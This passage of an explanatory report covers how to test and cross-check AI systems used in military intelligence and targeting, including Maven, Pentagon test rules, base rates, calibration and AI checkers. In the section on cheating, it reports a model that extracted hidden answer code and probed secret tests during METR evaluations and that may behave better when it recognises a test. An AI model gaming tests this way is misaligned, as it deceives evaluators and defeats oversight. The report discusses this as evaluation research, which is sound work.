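Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true usually takes too long for the person who has to act on it. Analysts can make the forecast more useful by adding signs that should appear earlier if it is right. For example, if the forecast is that a neighbour will attack in May, they can add that it would first move fuel and field hospitals to the border by 20 April. A commander can then ask for pictures of the border on that date. An AI system's forecast also has to be precise enough to be proved wrong, which "tensions may rise in the coming weeks" is not.

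Intentions are harder to check. A president who has moved troops to a border may not have decided whether to attack, in which case even a perfect source in his office could not say what he will do. Analysts can look for preparations that only an attack would require, such as field hospitals, or for steps that would make an attack harder, such as sending reservists home for the harvest. Such signs shift the odds, but a leader who is bluffing may set up field hospitals too.

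Sometimes even later events don't show whether the claim was true. If a government warns its neighbour that it knows about the plan to attack in May, and no attack comes, the warning may have worked or there may never have been a plan.

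## Measure how often the system is wrong, before and during use

When nobody can test a claim in time, an officer has to go by how often the system has been right before. Most of a system's alerts can be wrong even if it meets its supplier's promise of 99% accuracy, or if the staff remember no mistakes for months.

### Test the system for one stated use

Suppose an army wants software that marks possible missile launchers in satellite pictures of its northern border, so that a drone can take a closer look. The army can validate the software in five steps.

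1. Write down the use and the errors that would cost most. Here a false alert wastes a drone flight, but a launcher that the software misses may fire. The army can accept many false alerts to avoid a few misses. If someone later proposes to bomb whatever the software marks, false alerts will kill people, and the army has to test again for the new use.
2. Collect cases with known answers that resemble the field. Pictures of launchers on parade are tempting because everyone knows what they show, but nobody hides a launcher on a parade ground. The army could park its own launchers in a snowy forest and photograph them from orbit.
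3. Add deception and missing data. The test should include inflatable launchers, camouflage nets, cranes that look like launchers, and pictures half covered by cloud. For a chatbot, testers can ask about a ship that doesn't exist.
4. Give the same cases to the people who do the job now, with the time they normally have. It is also worth testing people who use the software, since that is how the army will work.
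5. Set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. The army might require the software to find 80% of launchers and at least one alert in five to be real. If it chooses the mark afterwards, an office that has already paid for the software will find that 74% is close enough.

The number of launchers in the test matters more than the number of pictures. If the software finds 45 out of 50 launchers, it scores 90%, but its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Adding 10,000 pictures of empty forest to the test wouldn't narrow that range.

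Asking a system about a ship that doesn't exist is a hard test. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that leading models invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time on HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark.

The same commentary gives the only recent public comparison of Maven with people. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Those figures date from 2024, and no outsider knows whether the gap has closed since. They also don't show whether Maven missed the other 40% or mislabeled them, which a buyer would most want to know. Even so, a system that finds 60% of objects may be more useful than more accurate analysts if it can examine every picture and they have time for only a few.

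A system's average accuracy can matter less than its accuracy in the conditions where it is used. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets there because the rest are under camouflage. In unfamiliar terrain, Maven's first models detected under 30% of objects, and at times under 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

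### What the test rules cover, and who is left to apply them

Much of this is already Pentagon policy for older kinds of AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which means testing a system under the conditions in which troops will use it. Program managers must give the agencies that run these tests access to the training data and the models. The manual describes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. They never see the fourth, which must include realistic scenarios and unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs.

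Testers must also attack the system, for instance by poisoning its data, and check whether users notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must test the model as part of the whole system too, because a perfect score for Maven's vision models would not have revealed the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

But the manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it has detailed rules for a program that marks trucks but none for a chatbot that identifies a ship's cargo. For tests during development, engineers can also use the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Guidebooks explain how to test, while instructions and manuals state what the Pentagon requires, according to slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

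Fewer people now oversee these tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts, and War on the Rocks puts it at about half the staff. The GAO, which audits for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

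The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began building clearer tests this spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme. War on the Rocks concludes that nobody in the Pentagon can independently test generative AI at the scale the department needs, and that it relies on suppliers' own benchmarks instead. This is a commentator's judgement, but the auditors' findings suggest the same. Hegseth's board can also waive testing requirements.

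Congress has ordered remedies, but they will be slow to arrive. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 created a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write a framework with performance standards and test procedures, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems. By those dates, a model that the Pentagon adopts this winter under Hegseth's 30-day rule will probably have had several successors. The act also requires each intelligence agency to track how well its AI systems work, and it orders risk-based testing standards for common uses, as Lawfare explains.

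### Why most alerts can be wrong when targets are rare

Suppose a system examines 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 objects. That gives 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only 8.7% of the 1,094 alerts are right.

The cause is the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. The same system gives very different results in different places:

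| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |

A supplier who tests the system on pictures, half of which show a target, can truthfully report that 99% of its alerts are right. An officer who applies that figure in the field will expect about 11 of 1,094 alerts to be false, when 999 of them are.

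Accuracy, which the Department of Defense manual defines as the percentage of correct classifications, is no better. The system above is right about 98,996 of the 100,000 objects, so its accuracy is 99%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The manual also calls for recall and precision, which are more useful. *Recall* is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 95%, and *precision* is the share of its alerts that are right, here 8.7%. A buyer should ask for both, and for the base rate in the test.

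A system with a precision of 8.7% can still be useful for choosing what analysts look at. At five minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 objects would take them about 8,300 hours. Reviewing only the 1,094 alerts takes 91 hours and misses five targets. But about 91% of the alerts are false, so the system is far too inaccurate for choosing what to bomb.

To get half its alerts right, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to below 0.1%, which is hard. Adding a second, independent sensor with the same error rates is often easier. If analysts keep only the objects that both sensors flag, they are left with about 90 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a precision of 90%. But if both sensors mistake the same cranes for launchers, most of the 999 false alerts will remain.

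### Compare stated confidence with results

Many systems attach a confidence to each claim. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Of all the claims a well-calibrated system gives 80%, about 80% are true. To measure this, an office groups checked claims by their stated confidence and counts. Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims checked | True | Share true |
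|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 122 | 61% |
| 70% | 200 | 136 | 68% |
| 80% | 200 | 142 | 71% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 99% | 200 | 164 | 82% |

The system's stated confidence is accurate for its low-confidence claims but far too high for its high-confidence ones. A commander who acts only on claims rated at 90% or more would expect 22 of those 400 claims to be false, but 86 are.

The *Brier score* measures this. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. This system scores 0.211. Since 714 of the 1,000 claims were true, assigning 71% to every claim without reading any of them would score 0.204. By this measure, the system's confidence figures were worse than using that single figure throughout, even though claims with higher confidence were true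 more often.

The office can correct much of this by relabelling. If it shows "75%" wherever the system produces "90%", and does the same for the other rows, the score improves to 0.199. That is only slightly better than the clerk's score, so the system's percentages do little to separate its good claims from its bad ones. The new labels may also become inaccurate when conditions differ from those in which the office did the counting. After the first snow, for example, only 50% of the claims labelled "75%" might be correct.

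### How language models do on questions like an analyst's

Few public measurements show how often these systems are wrong. In a 2025 thesis, Andrew Keith asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to classify states' political aims in past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a team of human researchers in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%, according to Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*. It would help to know how often a second human team would agree with the first, because even historians dispute war aims. If the two teams agreed in only 65% of cases, ChatGPT's 60% would be quite a good result.

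Factual questions have clearer answers. War on the Rocks reports that leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions in HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark. Because that range is so wide, an office has good reason to measure the particular model it uses. Newer models with access to documents may do much better.

Inconsistency also limits how accurate a model can be. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study often gave different answers to the same crisis question. When a question has one right answer, a model that gives two different answers is wrong at least once.

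An agency can run its own test of a model's forecasting, but it has to ask about events that haven't happened yet. If it asks about last year's coup, the model may have read about the coup in training, or its search tool may fetch an article from the day after. Each question should have an outcome that nobody can dispute, such as "Will the border crossing be open to trucks on 1 March?" The agency records the model's probability with the date and scores it once the outcome is known. It should give its own analysts the same questions, and also score a simple rule such as "nothing will change". If crossings like this one stay open in 19 months out of 20, someone who always answers 95% will be hard to beat.

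### What 300 clean checks prove

A system that passed its tests still needs checks in use. If an office picks 300 of the system's claims at random, checks each one fully, and finds no errors, the system may still be wrong about other claims.

If 1% of the claims were false, the chance of drawing 300 true ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The office can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Up to about 100 of 10,000 claims could still be false. When every checked claim is true, dividing three by the number of checks gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

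| Checks without an error | Error rate is probably below | False claims still possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 checks with no errors found, or 1,500 hours at half an hour each. The office with 20 reviewers, which checks 240 claims a day, would have to do nothing else for 12.5 working days. If it sets aside 12 of its daily checks for randomly chosen claims, it will complete 300 of these checks in 25 working days and 3,000 in about a year. For most uses, 300 checks will have to be enough.

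The calculation holds only if reviewers choose claims at random, rather than picking those that look interesting or quick to check, and recognise the errors in them. If they catch only half of the false claims they check, the limit doubles to 2%. The claims also need to be independent of each other. If all 300 depend on one list of companies, checking them is closer to doing a single check.

An office can also fool itself by repeating the test until the system passes. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of making no errors in a sample of 300. If a manager keeps ordering fresh samples and stops at the first one without errors, the system has about a 40% chance of passing within ten tries. The office should fix the sample size beforehand and count every sample it takes.

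None of these checks finds the targets the system missed, because a missed target produces no claim to check. To measure misses, an office needs targets it knows about from other sources, such as launchers that a human source reported, so that it can count how many of them the system found.

### Give dangerous claims their own sample

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claims are about buildings next to schools or hospitals, and the system is wrong about 20 of those and none of the others. Its overall error rate is only 0.2%. A random sample of 300 claims will contain about three of the 100 dangerous ones, and there is a 54% chance that it will contain none of the 20 errors. The office would then report that it found no errors, even though the system is wrong about one in five of its most dangerous claims.

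For a group this small, the office should check all 100, which takes 50 hours. If there were 5,000, it could check a sample of 300 from that group alone. It should do the same for any group where the system may behave differently, such as night pictures, a second language or a new region. An office can't do this for every group, so it should start with those in which a false claim could kill someone.

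### Test again when the model, the data or the enemy changes

An error rate applies only to one version of a system in one set of conditions. The system changes when a supplier replaces the model, an engineer adds a new camera, or somebody rewrites the instructions that the model receives with every question. Conditions change with the season, and when an enemy who has lost a few launchers starts hiding the rest under camouflage nets.

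The Department of Defense manual requires a plan for detecting such changes and deciding when to retest. Testers must also help detect drift in the incoming data and support reverting to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. If an intelligence office also kept the record of models and versions that the Pentagon requires for AI-generated code, it could find every claim a faulty version had produced.

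Suppliers now update models every few months or even weeks, so a full test of every update would be too slow. A faster method is to run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of past cases. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 40. The new version may have fixed 35 old mistakes and made 25 new ones, and someone should look at those 25. If ten of them are hospitals that the old version had recognised, the army should keep the old version for targeting, even though it makes more mistakes in total.

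A fixed test set becomes less reliable over time because developers gradually adjust the system to suit it. The manual has the hidden test set grow over time, which helps. Between tests, the number of alerts per day is a simple warning sign. If it jumps from 50 to 200 and no new enemy force explains the increase, the data has probably changed.

### When the system cheats on the test

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret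 tests checked.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle range is so wide.

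Someone deciding whether to rely on the model should prefer the first row. A real ship has no hidden file with the right answer, so a model that gets its marks by finding the file will fail in the field. For someone worried about what the model could do to a computer network, the cheating is a sign of skill, so 11.3 hours may be too low. An agency has to choose a scoring rule that suits the use, and it has to choose both the rule and the pass mark before the test.

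The Pentagon's manual requires keeping test data from the developers, which stops them from training a model on the answers. A model could still find the answers on the test computer, so testers have to keep them on a separate machine and read the logs of a sample of successful runs, not only the failed ones.

METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, so a model may come to behave better when it recognises a test. Random checks during use partly avoid this problem, because reviewers can choose which claims to check after the system has produced them.

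Suppliers can mislead a buyer even when the model doesn't cheat. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 questions, where each version has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are unrelated. The best version will score about 87% by luck, and the company will advertise that score. The remedy is to test the chosen version on new questions.

A buyer should also find out who could have prevented a test's results from being published. OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on secret information. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

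### Did Maven make strikes more accurate?

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in the field. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from 2019 that illustrates this gap. One night, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

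A test of vehicle detection would have counted this detection by Maven as correct, because there was a vehicle. But the detection provided no evidence for the separate claim that the people in it were fighters.

Shabibi's analysis, which The Intercept published together with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, also looks at Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers:

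| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose, from 64 to 153, so deaths per strike increased by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five, or from roughly 9 of 64 to 31 of 153, is also weak evidence of a change, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

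The bigger problem is that other things changed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule that commanders had to be nearly certain of not harming civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these factors, and he acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to isolate AI's effect because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version on Airwars' own site, notes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

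The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so they cover the last part of the "before" period. Strikes and deaths should have started to climb in spring 2017 if the rules caused the increase, or in December if Maven did. A month-by-month count might show which one did, although there were so few strikes that it could easily be inconclusive.

The casualty figures are also uncertain, because Airwars relies largely on local reports, which can be wrong or incomplete. The official count is no more reliable. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers the campaign since 2007, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while US forces have confirmed five. After a strike in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, according to The Intercept (2019). An agency that measured its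 error rate using the first announcement would have recorded the strike as a success.

So the Somali figures don't show that Maven made each strike more dangerous. They do fit the simpler explanation that Maven helped find more targets, which contributed to more strikes and therefore more deaths. That explanation is also unproven, because the looser rules would have had the same effect.

The case that AI made targeting more accurate is weaker still. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply contains no figures. The company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave some figures in a television interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in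 the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, those figures make each planner more than 1,000 times as productive, but they don't measure how many of the targets were correctly identified.

The Pentagon is well placed to keep records that could settle much of this. For every strike, it would record whether AI first found the target, what label and score the AI gave it, who confirmed it, and what investigators later found on the ground. It would keep the same records for strikes without AI, then compare the two groups of strikes under the same rules of engagement. But *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had instead cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database, and developed an AI assistant to speed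 up the work.

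## Use AI systems to check other AI systems

An office that can check only 12% of its claims will be tempted to have another AI system check the rest. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" and the functions that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike are early examples of this approach. An agency can run more copies of an AI checker whenever output grows, which it can't do with human reviewers.

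Suppose the office's system produces 10,000 claims in a five-day week, 500 of them false, and the 20 reviewers can check 1,200. If they choose claims at random, they will find about 60 of the false ones. Now suppose an AI checker reads all 10,000 first, misses 10% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 450 false claims and 475 of the 9,500 true ones. The reviewers can check all 925 and still have time for 275 others, and they find 450 false claims instead of about 60.

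That is a large gain, but it depends on the two error rates, and published experiments suggest the second is often much higher than 5%.

### Compare each claim with its cited source

The simplest design automates part of the work of tracing a claim:

1. Software splits a report into single claims and finds the passage that each one cites.
2. An ordinary program confirms that the passage exists.
3. A second model receives the claim and the passage, and answers whether the passage supports the claim.
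4. The software flags every claim for which the answer is no.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models at the third step. They used a long report on 25 subjects, with 624 pairs of claims and citations, and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. One planted error called the Taylor series in mathematics a finite sum, while the cited textbook calls it infinite. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest errors, such as crediting the wrong person, and nearly all of the plain contradictions. But depending on the model, they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the cited sources supported. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest and was not measurably better at judging support.

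If the checker in the example wrongly flagged 18% of true claims, it would flag 1,710 of them a week along with the 450 false ones, and the reviewers could check only a little over half of the flagged claims. The real rate might be lower, because Leung and colleagues wrote their single document to be difficult, and only about 115 of its citations were sound. An office can measure the rate by running the checker on a few hundred claims that its reviewers have already traced.

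AI checkers also sometimes find evidence where there is none. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, with a packet of short passages for each claim. When the packets held only passages about other claims, the models should nearly always have answered that there was not enough information, but they gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. One system rated "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" false because a passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Most of the verdicts given without proper evidence were right, perhaps because the models had learned the answers in training, but an agency couldn't rely on that when checking a claim about a secret cargo.

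A larger model isn't necessarily a better checker. When the packet contained the proper evidence, a model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of the 300 claims, while a model of the same family with 27 billion was right on only 156. The larger model declined to decide much more often. For example, it would not confirm that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage described the crime and the sentence but left out the names. The fact-checkers had accepted that passage, so this counted as a mistake. An intelligence office might well prefer the stricter answer, since the error in the invented ship report came from assuming that the cylinders in two documents were the same. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed their instructions on the smaller model, which may have favoured it.

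### Ask several models separately

An office can also give several models the same claim and evidence, without showing them each other's answers, and take the majority verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran their small model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, correct verdicts rose from 186 to 196.

Combining different models can add little or no accuracy over using the best one alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many pairs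 on which people disagree, so a panel might do better on plainer questions. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the best single model beat a panel on legal questions, scoring 90.5% against 84.3% for a vote of 15 models.

These comparisons slightly understate the value of panels, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. An office that has not tested its models on its own claims doesn't know which one to trust, and a vote protects it from picking a bad one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also found that, on reasoning problems, checking whether separately trained models agree is a better guide than asking one model repeatedly.

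Disagreement among models may be more useful than their majority vote. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model was right about nine times in ten. An office could have a person review every question on which the models disagree. With 15 models, though, at least one will probably disagree on many easy questions too, so a panel of two or three is more practical.

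### Have a model argue against the claim

People who prepare a decision often ask a colleague to challenge it. In the AI version, a model gives an answer and its reasons, a critic looks for errors, and a judge reads both and decides.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether an AI critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic was free to agree with the answer. As a baseline, the judge heard only from the model defending its answer. On a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of it, and further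 rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

In the pairings where criticism helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In one of the other pairings, the judge did its own working in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, but in 16% to 31% once a critic was added. Five pairings are too few to confirm this pattern, but an office could test for both conditions before it pays for a critic.

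Unlike programming problems, most intelligence claims don't have answers that a computer can check. Pavlíček and colleagues tried a more elaborate version on their fact-checking claims. One model proposed quotations for or against the claim, a second looked for counter-evidence, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. An auditor model then judged what each quotation showed, without knowing which side its proposer had meant it to support. By itself, this procedure was right on 153 to 164 claims, depending on the models, while the small model alone was right on 186. The procedure did worse mainly because it reached no verdict on almost half the claims. When it replaced the small model's verdict only where it reached one of its own, the total rose to 195, one less than the simple vote of five at a similar cost. The procedure does give a reviewer a list of quotations to read,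 which the vote doesn't.

### Let two models debate before a judge

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Experiments in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped human and AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but a 2024 study found much smaller gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments did worse with a single AI adviser than with a debate if the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An analyst who questions a chatbot about its own claim is in much the same position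 as a judge with a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three short turns. About half of the human judges started out with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about half.

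Debate helped people, but more than 40% still chose the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For AI judges, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be chance), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of the same model discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In similar panels that didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (26%) than an incorrect one (18%). An agency that uses several checkers should therefore collect their answers without letting them confer.

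### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

An agency's checker may be weaker than the system it checks, because it is older or small enough to run on a classified network. The evidence is encouraging for narrow tasks. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle test, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, but a critique from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro improved its score by 14 points. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model only criticised a strong model's answers, and the strong model improved them when it revised them. This suggests that finding a fault can be easier than giving a verdict.

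Another approach is to give the weak model an easier task. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a small model only extracts simple facts from the record of an AI agent's actions, and a conventional program applies logical rules to those facts. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model detected deception by agents ten times its size far better than judges that relied on a language model alone.

Without such help, an AI judge tends to repeat its own mistakes when it marks other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used each model's answers to exam questions as the answer key for marking other models. The judges gave weaker models too much credit, especially models from the judge's own company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They gave stronger models too little credit because they rejected correct answers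 to questions they had got wrong.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured this for 71 models on exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Colombian legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

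AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Better models may be more likely to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If each model is wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of also being wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92).

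A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli and Hossain et al. applied it to their panels, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel of models that checked product labels in online shops.

| Panel | Models | Average correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
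| Hossain and colleagues, older open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand models would provide less information than two independent votes. The formula doesn't predict accuracy, though. The three leading models were right far more often than the ten older ones.

Suppose the office adds a second checker that also misses 10% of the 500 false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 true ones. People see any claim that either checker flags. If the two checkers' errors are unrelated, only 5 false claims will get past both (500 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second checker misses 60% of the 50 that the first missed, 30 will get past both. The table assumes that the second checker also repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms.

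| | Unrelated errors | 60% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both miss | 5 | 30 |
| True claims that at least one flags | 926 | 665 |
| Claims for people to review | 1,421 | 1,135 |
| False claims among those both clear | 1 in 1,716 | 1 in 296 |

An officer who wrongly assumes that the two checkers' errors are unrelated will think that claims cleared by both are almost six times as reliable as they are. The second checker is still worth having, because it adds 210 reviews and finds 20 more false claims. Reviewing 210 claims picked at random from those the first checker had cleared would find about one false claim.

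The 60% figure comes from comparing chatbot answers and could be quite different for ship cargoes. An office can measure the figure for cargoes by giving both checkers a few hundred claims it already knows are false.

### Choose checkers that make different mistakes

The usual advice is to buy models from different suppliers, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from the same company. Pavlíček and colleagues found no benefit from using an auditor from a different family. They had more success combining a cautious model with one that decided readily, which corrected more of the cautious model's verdicts.

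Mixing strong and weak models also reduces shared error. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. The small models are wrong too often to be given an equal vote, and a mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate than the three best models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%). But a small model could still be useful for flagging claims that the strong models have cleared.

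Giving the checkers different evidence probably matters more than using different models. If a translator turned "oxygen bottles" into "steel cylinders", every checker that reads only the translation will accept the error, whoever built the checker. One checker could read the translation and another the original Farsi, or one could look at the morning's satellite picture and another at a picture from a different company.

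The checker should also never see the first model's reasoning. Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposers' conclusions from their auditor because earlier research had found that a judging model shown a score shifts its verdict towards that score, even when told to ignore it. The office should therefore send the checker only the claim and the source, without the first model's explanation or its "79%".

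Some checks need no language model. A short program can calculate that a ship reported in two ports 1,200 nautical miles apart on consecutive days would have had to travel at 50 knots, which no cargo ship can do. It can also compare dates, add up quantities and test whether coordinates lie in the country the report names. Like a proof checker, it gives the same result every time and doesn't share a language model's misconceptions. It can still be wrong if a model extracted the wrong date or if the rule is too crude. One of Pavlíček and colleagues' cases was the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, when three passages put the share between 8% and 11%. Three of the models, judging alone, correctly rejected the claim. The elaborate procedure reached no verdict because one of its rules barred it from comparing figures for a period the claim hadn't stated.

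### Which claims a checker may clear alone

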